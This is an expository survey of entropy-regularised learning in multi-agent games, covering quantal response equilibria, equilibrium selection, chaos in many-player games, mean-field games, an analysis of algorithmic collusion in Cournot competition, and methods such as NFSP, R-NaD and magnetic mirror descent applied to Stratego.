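Zero-sum games with more than two players aren't necessarily easy to solve, because any game can be made zero-sum by adding a player who absorbs everyone else's gains and losses. Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, studied games in which each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from two-player games with its neighbours in a network, and all players' payoffs add up to zero. They proved that fictitious play converges to a stationary Nash equilibrium if the network is a star, with one central player connected to all the others. For other networks, computing even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, which means a fast algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm.

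*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) avoids this obstacle by studying games that end after H steps, where strategies can depend on the step. With entropy and a forecast, the players' final strategies have exploitability at most ε after about N²H³ log A/ε updates, where N is the number of players. This matches the 1/ε rate for two players. Unlike Cen and colleagues' method, Ma's method updates values and strategies in a single loop, but every player must know the whole game and see everyone's current strategy.

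Ma leaves future entropy out of the continuation values. With two players, subtracting the opponent's entropy keeps the game zero-sum. In a network, crediting every player with its own future entropy would make the total positive and break the zero-sum structure that the proof relies on. Ma's learners therefore approach the reward-only version of QRE, while those of Baudin and Laraki and of Cen and colleagues approach the version with entropy along the whole path. The difference vanishes as τ goes to zero, but the strategies can differ at a fixed temperature.

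All these methods need a separate entry for every state, which is impossible when there are too many to list. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, instead represent the values as weighted sums of d known features. At each step, their algorithm computes an equilibrium of the estimated one-shot game. They use a version of QRE in which players are also averse to risk, because a tiny error in the estimated payoffs can change a Nash equilibrium sharply. They prove that, under their conditions, their equilibrium changes by at most a constant times the error.

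Over K episodes of H steps, the regret is at most of order

L·B·√(K·d³H³), with B = H(1 + τ log |A|),

plus KH times the approximation errors. L depends on the players' attitude to risk in the environment, and |A| is the number of actions. The number of states doesn't appear. If the approximation errors are zero, average regret falls like 1/√K, but otherwise it stops at a level set by those errors.

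A lower temperature improves this bound, because smaller entropy bonuses reduce the range of values the algorithm has to estimate. The bound counts episodes of experience and treats the error in solving each one-shot game as a separate term, while the earlier results count the rounds players need to find the equilibrium themselves. In the work of Gonzales and colleagues, lowering the temperature still has a drawback, because it makes the response more sensitive to errors in the estimated payoffs.

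## What exploration does when several agents learn, 2002–2026

Lowering the temperature brings players closer to a Nash equilibrium, but it can also change how many equilibria there are and which one the players reach. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call the randomness added by entropy "exploration", because a single agent needs it to try actions whose payoffs it doesn't know. In a game, the same randomness also makes a player harder to predict, can stop strategies from cycling, and can determine which of several equilibria the players settle on.

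These effects are easiest to separate when the players have nothing to learn from trying unfamiliar actions. Suppose they all know the payoff table and see each other's mixed strategies, and their strategies follow the Q-learning dynamics, which add an entropy term to the replicator equation. In matching pennies, entropy still makes the strategies converge instead of circling endlessly, and an opponent still can't exploit a player who mixes evenly. In a coordination game, being hard to predict hurts the players, and the temperature determines whether they can coordinate at all.

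### One equilibrium or three

Suppose that two players each earn 1 if they choose the same action, A or B, and 0 if they choose different ones. If one player chooses A with probability x, the other expects 2x − 1 more from A than from B. In every quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of this game, both players choose A with the same probability, which satisfies

x = 1/(1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/τ)).

An even mix, x = ½, solves this equation at every temperature. The right-hand side has slope 1/(2τ) there. If τ is 0.5 or more, the slope is at most 1 and there is no other solution. If τ is below 0.5, the right-hand side is steeper than the left, and two more solutions appear:

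| Temperature τ | Probability of A in each QRE | Payoff in the outer QREs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | none exist |
| 0.45 | 0.237, 0.5, 0.763 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.145, 0.5, 0.855 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 0.021, 0.5, 0.979 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.5, 0.99995 | 1.00 |

The even mix also becomes unstable when τ is below 0.5. The eigenvalues of the Q-learning dynamics at the even mix are −τ + ½ and −τ − ½. The first is positive when τ is below 0.5, so a small joint lean towards A grows until the players reach the outer QRE.

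At τ = 0.6 each player earns only 0.5. Neither could earn more by changing strategy alone, because A and B have the same expected payoff against an even mix. A logit response loses at most τ log n relative to a best response when the opponents' strategies are fixed, but this bound doesn't limit what the players lose together when their randomness keeps them from coordinating.

It is a common mistake to think that every game has a unique QRE at any positive temperature. Uniqueness depends on the payoffs as well as the temperature. In the coordination game, if the players choose A with probabilities x and y, the QREs are the flat points of

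xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) + τH(x) + τH(y),

where H(x) is the entropy of choosing A with probability x. The payoff part has a cross derivative of 2, and each entropy term curves downwards by at least 4τ. The function is therefore strictly concave, with a single flat point, when 4τ exceeds 2. In a two-player zero-sum game the corresponding payoff terms cancel, so there any positive temperature gives a unique QRE.

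Kianercy and Galstyan (2012), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, worked out the rest points for every two-player, two-action game and found that the strategies always converge at positive temperatures. With two actions per player, the shrinking volume that Coucheney and colleagues described is an area. A cycle would enclose a constant area, so there are no cycles. Convergence also depends on the form of the randomness. Kianercy and Galstyan cite simulations of the prisoner's dilemma in which players who usually chose the best-looking action, and occasionally one at random, never converged from some starting points.

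If one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, there is only one QRE. Coordination games have three at low temperatures and one at high temperatures. When A and B are equally good, the outer two merge smoothly at the centre as the temperature rises. More often, one of them meets the unstable middle QRE and both disappear, leaving only the QRE near the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, that is the equilibrium whose action earns more against an opponent who mixes evenly.

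Unequal temperatures can even create a stable QRE that corresponds to no Nash equilibrium. Suppose that choosing A instead of B earns player 1 an extra 1.1 if player 2 chooses A and an extra 0.1 if player 2 chooses B. Player 2 prefers A only if player 1 chooses it more than 80 per cent of the time. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose A. Now let player 1's temperature be 0.3 and player 2's almost zero. If player 2 chooses A, player 1 chooses A 97.5 per cent of the time, so player 2 keeps choosing A. But if player 2 chooses B, player 1 gains little from A and chooses it only 58 per cent of the time, so player 2 keeps choosing B. This second outcome disappears when player 1's temperature falls below about 0.07. Kianercy and Galstyan found that a stable QRE of this kind cannot occur in a two-action game when the temperatures are equal.

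### A temporary rise in temperature

When a QRE disappears, the effect on the players can be permanent. In the stag hunt, joint stag pays each hunter 4, hunting stag alone pays 1, and hare always pays 3. Suppose that the hunters start near joint stag, slowly raise their temperature and then lower it again:

| Temperature τ | Probability of stag | Payoff to each hunter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, at the start | 0.99995 | 4.00 |
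| 0.3, on the way up | 0.938 | 3.76 |
| 0.35, at the peak | 0.003 | 2.99 |
| 0.3, on the way down | 0.001 | 3.00 |
| 0.1, at the end | less than 0.0001 | 3.00 |

The QRE near joint stag exists only up to τ ≈ 0.321, where the hunters still choose stag 88 per cent of the time. Just above that temperature, their strategies move to the QRE near joint hare. They stay near joint hare when the temperature is lowered again, because that QRE exists at every temperature. Each hunter's payoff ends up a quarter lower than before the exploration, even though both knew all the payoffs from the start.

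Leonardos and Piliouras proved that a spell of exploration can multiply or divide everyone's payoff by any factor, even if only one player explores and eventually stops. This is possible because the temperature at which an equilibrium disappears depends on the players' incentives to switch, not on how high its payoffs are. In the stag hunt, for example, giving each hunter an extra 296 whenever the other hunts stag leaves those incentives, and therefore the QREs, unchanged, but the spell now lowers each hunter's payoff from 300 to 3. If each hunter instead gets an extra 397 whenever the other hunts hare, the same spell raises their payoffs from 4 to 400.

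In their experiments, Leonardos and Piliouras compared two exploration schedules. One lowered the temperature steadily from a high value to zero, while the other raised it from a low value and then lowered it again. In a stag hunt, enough exploration by either player moved both to the risk-dominant equilibrium, wherever they had started. This reduced their payoffs from 3 to 1.5. Exploration also led players to the risk-dominant equilibrium in a game where that equilibrium was better for both, so there it could help them.

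The outcome was less predictable in battle of the sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different equilibria. Changing only player 2's schedule led to a different equilibrium. The final temperature is therefore not enough to predict which equilibrium the players reach.

Leonardos and Piliouras also tested a potential game with ten actions per player and randomly drawn values, starting runs near each of the 100 pairs of actions. At low temperature, the strategies settled at many different local maxima of the potential. After one cycle of heating and cooling, every run ended at the global maximum. The stag hunt follows the same pattern, because its potential is highest at joint hare. Exploration can lead to a high potential in both games, but this benefits the players only if their payoffs rise with the potential.

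Garrido-Merchán lists this tendency to select the risk-dominant equilibrium as one place where the analogy with single-agent learning fails. Gradually lowering the entropy weight, as many deep learning programs do, may select an equilibrium as well as improve accuracy.

### Cycles and chaos

The argument that rules out cycles works only in two dimensions. When two players have three actions each, their strategies move in four dimensions, where a loop encloses no volume, so shrinking volumes don't rule out a cycle.

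In 2002, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied reinforcement learners playing rock-paper-scissors. According to *Stochastic Evolution Dynamic of the Rock–Scissors–Paper Game*, they found that learning could follow a simple or a complex path depending on the starting point, with Hamiltonian chaos in the zero-sum game. In chaos, two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different strategies. Hamiltonian chaos preserves volume, so it can occur in the Q-learning dynamics only at temperature τ = 0. At any positive temperature, these dynamics converge in a two-player zero-sum game.

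Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied learning in typical games with more players by drawing the payoffs at random and varying how closely the players' interests agreed, from zero-sum to identical payoffs. Their players know their own payoffs and respond to the others' exact mixed strategies, so missing information cannot explain a failure to converge. The temperatures below are in units of the typical spread between the payoffs of a player's actions when everyone else plays all actions with equal probability.

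At high temperatures, the players' strategies converge to a single rest point. At low temperatures, they reach one of several rest points if the players' interests agree, but usually become chaotic if those interests conflict. A small change in temperature can change the type of behaviour. In a game with three players and 20 actions each, the strategies followed a cycle at a temperature of 0.76 and became chaotic at 0.74. At 0.2, the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰ over time.

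For unrelated payoffs and very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculated that p players need a temperature above

√(e(p − 1)),

where e ≈ 2.718. This is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three, 4.95 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. When p is large, nearly the same boundary applies to all the competitive games they studied, including zero-sum ones. Two-player zero-sum games are a special case in which any positive temperature is enough. With three or more players, a zero-sum game can be chaotic over a whole range of positive temperatures.

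Players at these high temperatures barely respond to their payoffs, so entropy can stabilise a large random game only by making everyone play almost uniformly. The same calculation implies that, at the boundary, the probability of an action typically differs from an equal share by only about 10 per cent with a hundred players, compared with 131 per cent with two.

The evidence for many players comes mainly from the formula. A game with ten players and ten actions each has 10¹¹ payoffs, so Sanders and colleagues simulated at most five players, with four actions each. They classified a run as chaotic if it hadn't settled into a fixed point or cycle after 500,000 steps. Random payoffs lack the structure of many real games. In potential games, for example, learning converges to a connected set of QREs at any positive temperature, however many players there are.

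*Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2024) extended the calculation to games in which the players' interests agree. The temperature needed for a single rest point rises with the number of players and how closely their interests agree. With many players and identical payoffs, it is about twice as high as in zero-sum games. Below that temperature, the players usually converge, but which rest point they reach depends on where they start. In competitive games, the problem at low temperatures is stability instead.

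Chan and colleagues also found a limit to how well entropy keeps players sampling all their actions. Their theory predicts that, as the number of actions grows, the probability of playing some of them falls faster than an equal share would, although it stays positive in any finite game. These actions make up a constant fraction of the total, predicted to be 0.74 per cent with two players, unrelated payoffs and a temperature of 1.8. Simulations were broadly consistent with this effect but could not confirm its exact size.

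### Networks of players

Sanders and colleagues let every player's payoff depend on everyone else's action. In many applications, players interact only with a few neighbours. Leonte and colleagues studied networks in which each link carries the same two-player game and a player's payoff is the sum over all their links. They proved that the Q-learning dynamics converge to a unique QRE from every starting point if every player's temperature satisfies

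τ > δ · ρ.

Here δ measures how much the payoffs of linked players agree. If A and B are the two players' payoff matrices, each with the player's own actions as rows, δ is the largest factor by which A + Bᵀ can stretch a vector. When every link carries a zero-sum game, δ = 0 and any positive temperature is enough. The other factor, ρ, is the network's spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which players are linked. When every player has d neighbours, ρ = d.

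The number of players doesn't appear directly in this condition. Leonte and colleagues tested the condition's implications by running the discrete-time algorithm on random networks of up to 200 players, with 4,000 rounds per run. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, temperatures below 2 were enough for convergence with more than 150 players when any two players had a 5 per cent chance of being linked. When that chance was 75 per cent, learning could fail to converge with as few as 25 players.

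The condition is sufficient but can be far from necessary. In the coordination game with a payoff of 1 for matching, A + Bᵀ is twice the identity matrix, so δ = 2. For two players ρ = 1, and the condition requires τ above 2, although the QRE is already unique above 0.5. The concavity argument extends to coordination games on any network and gives an exact threshold of ρ/2:

| Network | Spectral radius | Temperature that guarantees convergence | Exact threshold for a unique QRE |
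|---|---|---|---|
| Two players | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ring of 100 players | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Star with 99 arms | 9.95 | 19.9 | 4.97 |
| 100 players, all linked | 99 | 198 | 49.5 |

The general condition varies correctly with the network here, but it is always four times stricter than necessary. Much of the difference between sparse and dense networks also comes from the scale of the payoffs. A player with 99 neighbours can earn 99 in a round, while a player in the ring can earn at most 2. If each player earned the average over neighbours instead of the sum, the exact threshold would be 0.5 for the pair, the ring and the fully linked network.

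### Large populations

When there are too many players to track individually, a mean-field game treats them as a continuum. Each player responds to the distribution of the others across states, and in equilibrium their best responses reproduce that distribution. The simplest way to look for an equilibrium is to compute the best policy against the current distribution, compute the distribution that policy would produce, and repeat.

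*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) gives an example in which this method fails. Each agent goes left or right and then receives a penalty equal to the share of agents that made the same choice. The equilibrium is an even split. But if 60 per cent are on the left, the best response is to go right, so everyone goes right, and then everyone goes left.

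They proved that the problem is general. If the rule for choosing a best policy selects from a finite list, as it does when policies are deterministic, the update either does not depend on the crowd's current distribution or jumps at some point. The usual proof of convergence requires the update to shrink the distance between every pair of possible crowd distributions, and an update that jumps cannot do this.

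Cui and Koeppl replace the best policy with a softmax policy, computed from either soft or ordinary Q-values. Both versions converge if the temperature τ is high enough. In the left–right example their condition is τ > 1, but a direct calculation shows that 0.5 is enough. At τ = 0.25, a crowd that starts with 60 per cent on the left has 31 per cent there in the next round, then 82 and then 7. The share on the left eventually alternates between 97.9 and 2.1 per cent.

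The outer QREs of the coordination game have these same probabilities, and the threshold there is also 0.5, because the two update rules differ only in sign. But the threshold has a different cause in each case. The crowd has one equilibrium at every temperature and misses it by overreacting, so averaging past crowds, as in fictitious play, makes it converge even when τ is small. In the coordination game, the number of equilibria changes at 0.5, and averaging cannot make the even mix stable below that temperature.

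The usual tradeoff also applies to games with many players. Cui and Koeppl proved that as the temperature τ goes to zero, the softmax equilibria become approximate Nash equilibria of games with sufficiently many players, but the simple iteration may no longer find them. One of their remedies is to penalise divergence from a reference policy instead of rewarding entropy. They solve the game, use the solution as the new reference, and repeat, which improves the approximation while keeping the temperature high. They also combined their method with fictitious play in larger problems.

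Overreaction can be worse than alternation. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) proved that a large and diverse population can behave chaotically even when its members' interests are strongly aligned, and that the chaos can make everyone worse off. The population's average behaviour still converges when averaged over time, much as average play does when fictitious play is used in matching pennies.

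### Selection by changing beliefs

Players can also select an equilibrium by randomising their beliefs instead of their actions. Wang and Wu study players who each hold a belief about the others' policies and play the soft-optimal response to it for many rounds. Some of the players then test whether their observations fit their beliefs. A player whose belief fails the test draws a new one at random. A player whose belief passes usually keeps it, but draws a new one anyway with probability

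ξ^f(V),

where ξ is a small positive number, V is the discounted payoff the player expects and f is an increasing function. Players who expect to do well are therefore less likely to reconsider.

As ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time in approximate equilibria that maximize the smallest f(V) among the players. The player with the smallest f(V) is most likely to draw a new belief. Under Wang and Wu's assumptions, one such change can make everyone's beliefs fail their tests. The players can then move to any other equilibrium, so how long an equilibrium lasts depends on the player with the smallest f(V).

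This rule reverses the outcome of the stag hunt. Let f(V) be the payoff per round and ξ = 0.01. A hunter whose belief passes the test draws a new belief with probability 0.01³ (one in a million) at joint hare and 0.01⁴ (one in a hundred million) at joint stag. Joint stag therefore lasts about a hundred times as long, and its advantage grows as ξ falls. But a smaller ξ also makes the hunters slower to leave joint hare if they start there.

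Randomness in the hunters' actions favours the opposite outcome. Wang and Wu mention log-linear learning, in which players revise their actions one at a time using logit responses. In a potential game, the long-run frequency of each joint action is proportional to exp(Φ/τ), where Φ is the potential. Φ is 1 when both hunters choose stag and 2 when both choose hare, so at τ = 0.2 they both choose hare e⁵ (about 148) times as often as they both choose stag.

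In Wang and Wu's method, the selected equilibrium depends on f, which sets how the chance of drawing a new belief varies with payoffs. It does not depend on the entropy weight, which only has to be small enough for the players' responses to form an approximate Nash equilibrium. A designer can choose f to favour one player. Suppose that in a battle of the sexes, one equilibrium gives player 1 a payoff of 1.5 and player 2 a payoff of 1, and the other gives them 1 and 2. If f is the payoff itself, the smaller of the two players' values is 1 in both equilibria, so the rule favours neither. Halving f for player 1 changes the smaller values to 0.75 and 0.5, which selects the equilibrium player 1 prefers. Halving it for player 2 instead selects the other equilibrium.

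### Algorithmic collusion

Wang and Wu cite simulations in which firms that use Q-learning sustain collusive behaviour, and they apply their theorem to the same problem. In Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs, choose whole-number outputs from 0 to 12, and face a price of 12 minus their total output, but never below zero. In the one-shot equilibrium, each produces 4 and earns 16. If each produced 3, both would earn 18, the highest average profit possible. But if one firm secretly produced 4 or 5 while the other still produced 3, it would earn 20.

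Firms that remember past outputs can prevent this. Suppose both produce 3 unless either deviated in the last two rounds, in which case both produce 4. A firm that cheats gains 2 once and then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds. If the firms observe outputs perfectly, cheating is unprofitable when the discount factor γ satisfies γ + γ² > 1, which means γ above about 0.62.

Producing 4 in every round is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the existence of a collusive equilibrium doesn't explain why firms would reach it. Wang and Wu's rule offers an explanation: firms that earn less are more likely to draw new beliefs. They proved that if the firms have long enough memories, are patient enough and observe outputs accurately enough, a designer can choose the learning parameters so that every long-run outcome is collusive, with the lowest-earning firm making more than the lowest-earning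 firm does in the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, each one's profit can come arbitrarily close to the most it could earn if all of them produced the same amount.

Longer memory never lowers the smallest payoff the rule selects, as measured by the firms' own beliefs. A firm that remembers three rounds can ignore the oldest and behave as if it remembered two, so every equilibrium available with two rounds of memory remains available with three.

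Entropy has a different role in this result than in the stag hunt with a changing temperature. The temperature must be low enough for the firms to follow the collusive pattern reliably, because frequent random deviations would keep triggering the punishment. The firms move towards collusion because of the rule for changing beliefs. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't have this rule, so the theorem does not explain the simulations that Wang and Wu cite.

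The rule is also hard to run. The firms must know the game, coordinate the timing of their tests and repeatedly restart play to collect data. Even two firms with 13 possible outputs each and a memory of two rounds need a policy for 28,731 histories.

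## Fictitious play against regularised self-play in large games, 2016–2026

A policy with 28,731 entries fits easily into a computer's memory. But nobody could list every entry of a policy for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and more than 10³³ arrangements are possible. A program for Stratego needs a neural network, which can choose moves in positions that did not appear in its training. It also has to randomise, because players hide information from each other and an opponent can exploit a predictable player, as in matching pennies.

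In these imperfect-information games, a policy gives a distribution over actions for each information state, which is everything a player has observed so far. The simplest way to train a policy is self-play, in which a network plays against itself and reinforces the actions that win. Without averaging or entropy, self-play tends to cycle. Deep learning researchers first tried to stop the cycling with Brown's averaging, and later with penalties like the entropy term.

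### Neural fictitious self-play

Finding a best response to a fixed opponent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so a deep learning program can solve it approximately. In 2016 Johannes Heinrich and David Silver used this fact to turn Brown's rule into neural fictitious self-play (NFSP). Each player has two networks. One learns Q-values and supplies an approximate best response. The other learns to imitate the actions the first has chosen throughout training, so it approximates the player's average strategy.

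During training the players mostly use their average networks, so each best-response network faces the opponent that fictitious play prescribes. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested an implementation in which a player uses its best-response network with a default probability of 0.1, which supplies new examples for the average network to imitate.

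Imitation also avoids the problem that state-by-state averaging caused in the earlier two-door example. The imitating network is trained only on the buttons that the player pressed, so it learns the good button behind both doors and earns 1 instead of ½. Its behaviour matches that of a player who picks one past strategy at random before each game and sticks to it, which is the correct average in games with several moves.

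Exact fictitious play takes a lot of computation at this scale because each new best response requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. NFSP instead updates both networks a little at a time, so neither is exact and Robinson's convergence theorem doesn't apply.

### DeepNash and the moving reference

In 2021 Julien Perolat and colleagues proposed changing the rewards so that the strategies in use would converge and nobody would need an average. Players who follow the regularised leader circle the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and a penalty can damp that motion. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, write the new reward of player i as

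r − τ log(πᵢ(aᵢ)/ρᵢ(aᵢ)) + τ log(πⱼ(aⱼ)/ρⱼ(aⱼ)),

where r is the original reward, ρ is a reference policy and j is the opponent. Averaged over the player's own actions, the first penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference. The last term credits the player with the opponent's penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum. Baudin and Laraki subtract the opponent's entropy for the same reason.

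Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes the three steps of the full method, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD). The program transforms the game with a reference policy, learns until it finds a solution of the transformed game, and makes that solution the next reference policy, then repeats the process.

The version of matching pennies in which the row player earns 3 for matching on heads shows why this helps. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, the first solution is the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) given earlier. Using each solution as the next reference gives:

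| Solution | Row's probability of heads | Column's probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.401 |
| 2 | 0.585 | 0.323 |
| 3 | 0.531 | 0.297 |
| 4 | 0.489 | 0.306 |
| 5 | 0.477 | 0.325 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0.339 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The solutions spiral in towards the Nash equilibrium, and near it each step removes about a third of the remaining distance. The temperature stays at 1 throughout. A fixed uniform reference would need a temperature near zero to get this close.

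DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash combined R-NaD with deep self-play. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, DeepNash was the first program to reach human-expert level in a complex board game without search. DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached an all-time top-three ranking on Gravon, then described as the largest online Stratego platform.

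That evaluation was weaker than it sounds. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that most strong players had left Gravon by then. The remaining opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for recurring weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. Its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

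### Magnetic mirror descent

R-NaD has an inner problem to solve before each change of reference. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a simpler rule, magnetic mirror descent, that a player can apply once per round. If qₜ lists the current action values and πₜ is the current policy, the next policy maximises

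Σ π(a)qₜ(a) − τD(π, ρ) − (1/η)D(π, πₜ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ρ is the reference policy, or "magnet", and η is the step size. The first penalty pulls the policy towards the magnet. The second limits how far it moves in one round. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) proportional to [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(τη) · exp(ηqₜ(a))]^(1/(1 + τη)).

If the magnet is uniform, its factor drops out, and this is the update derived earlier for an agent with both an entropy bonus and a divergence penalty, whose weight κ is now 1/η. Older action values fade by a factor of w = 1/(1 + τη) per update, so a player who starts from a uniform policy uses

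πₜ₊₁ proportional to exp(q̄ₜ/τ), with q̄ₜ = (1 − w)(qₜ + w·qₜ₋₁ + w²·qₜ₋₂ + …).

This is a softmax with temperature τ over an exponentially weighted average of past action values. In a two-player game with one state, it is smooth fictitious play with the fading memory described for Q-learners. With τ = η = 0.1, w is 0.990 and the latest 70 rounds carry half the weight.

Sokota and D'Orazio's theorem says that both players converge to the QRE of a two-player zero-sum game if

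η ≤ τ/L²,

where L is the largest absolute payoff. The divergence from the QRE then shrinks at least by the factor 1/(1 + τη) per round. In matching pennies, L is 1 and the condition is η ≤ τ.

The earlier local analysis of matching pennies gave a limit of 2τ²/(1 + τ²) on the weight of the newest observation. That weight is now τη/(1 + τη), so for τ below 1 the even mix is locally stable when

η < 2τ/(1 − τ²).

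For τ of 1 or more, any step size is stable.

| Temperature τ | Largest η in the theorem | Local limit on η | Rounds to halve the divergence at the theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.417 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.202 | 70 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0200 | 6,932 |

At low temperatures the general guarantee is about half the local limit, and it is exactly half at every temperature when both are measured by the weight on the newest observation. The guaranteed value, η = τ, is also the best choice for this game. It makes small deviations shrink as fast as they can without a forecast, and the divergence falls by exactly the factor in the theorem. The theorem is therefore much less conservative here than the conditions for networks of players, which were four times too strict in coordination games.

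In practice, the condition means that deep learning programmers should lower the step size when they lower the temperature. For games with several moves, the proof covers only policies written in a form that tracks the probability of whole sequences of actions, but programs apply the update separately at each information state. The fixed points of this local update are the reward-only version of QRE that McKelvey and Palfrey defined for sequential games. The local update also converged in Sokota and D'Orazio's experiments, and Kubicek and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kalogiannis and Farina that extends convergence guarantees to it.

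### Seven thousand training runs

Magnetic mirror descent closely resembles existing single-agent reinforcement learning methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common of them, raises the probability of actions that did better than expected, adds an entropy bonus, and clips each update to keep the policy from moving far. Rudolph and colleagues therefore suspected that PPO had a poor reputation in imperfect-information games only because nobody had tuned it well.

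Rudolph and colleagues tested this on five two-player zero-sum games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and standard and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's pieces. In Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of a board. In the abrupt versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. The games have 6 million to 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, a common test game. The researchers wrote software that computes exact exploitability for all five games, mostly in under two minutes, so they didn't have to infer strength from matches between programs.

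Seven algorithms took part:

| Algorithm | Idea behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Close to the best in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle, with learned best responses | Poor, apart from occasional success in standard Dark Hex |
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Uncompetitive in every game |
| R-NaD | Moving reference policy | Close to the best in a few cases, usually worse |
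| PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent | Generic policy gradients | Best, and about level with each other |

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the standard method for games small enough to store in a table, runs a regret-minimising rule at every information state and averages the resulting strategies. Phasic policy gradient (PPG) is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

Rudolph and colleagues tuned the algorithms in two stages. For each pair of game and algorithm, they first drew 50 random settings, multiplying most default values by a power of two between ⅛ and 8, and trained each setting with three random seeds, for a total of 5,250 runs of 10 million steps each. They then retrained the five best settings for each pair with ten new seeds, which took another 1,750 runs. The best of 50 settings usually owes part of its score to luck, and retraining with new seeds removes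 that advantage. None of NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER or R-NaD outperformed the generic methods in either stage, and direct matches gave a similar ranking.

The entropy weight had a large effect, and on average the generic methods did best with weights between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01, which suits single agents but leaves players in these games too predictable. Earlier researchers who ran PPO with the defaults would have concluded that it didn't work.

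Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established their hypothesis. Four of the five games resemble each other. They tested only one algorithm from each of the older families, using the original versions of NFSP and PSRO although dozens of variants exist. Better settings may lie outside the ranges they searched, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. The default settings also weren't equally good starting points. The generic methods' default entropy weight came from work on magnetic mirror descent that had used two of the same games, whereas NFSP's defaults came from an example for Leduc poker.

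### Which version of fictitious play lost

The comparison is evidence against averaging best responses as NFSP does, but much weaker evidence against smooth fictitious play. NFSP's best-response network has no entropy term and picks the action with the highest Q-value, apart from a small and shrinking chance of a random one. Its policy can jump whenever two Q-value estimates cross, and the second network must smooth out the jumps by imitation.

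Even without neural networks, exact best responses are slow in these games. Rudolph and colleagues also ran several methods for 512 iterations using complete tables, which removes all learning errors:

| Game | Exploitability with fictitious play | With CFR | With discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
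| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

Fictitious play does well only in standard Dark Hex, where the first player has a strategy that always wins and neither player needs to randomise. In the other three games it is between 6 and 18 times as exploitable as plain CFR. CFR also averages its strategies, so averaging doesn't explain why fictitious play is slow here. Unlike fictitious play, CFR responds to past play with a mixture of actions that keeps regret low, and smooth fictitious play does the same with a softmax. This agrees with the theory that exact fictitious play can be arbitrarily slow, while the smoothed rule reaches Karlin's rate in every zero-sum game.

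Magnetic mirror descent, one of the three winners, is a form of smooth fictitious play when the game has one state. This equivalence doesn't carry over to games with many information states, as the earlier example of averaged Q-values showed. PPO is less closely related to smooth fictitious play. Its clipping limits the size of each step, as the second divergence penalty does, but doesn't produce an exact weighted average. The comparison didn't include a deep version of smooth fictitious play that weights all past rounds equally.

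R-NaD penalises divergence from a reference, as the winning methods do, but it usually lost to them. This result also makes it harder to conclude that regularisation in general beats fictitious play.

### Superhuman Stratego

Sokota and Vinitsky's team applied the lesson about temperature and step size to full Stratego. They trained their program, Ataraxos, with strong regularisation and large updates at first, then reduced both. They call this coordinated reduction the core innovation of their training method. Its theoretical counterpart is the step-size condition for magnetic mirror descent.

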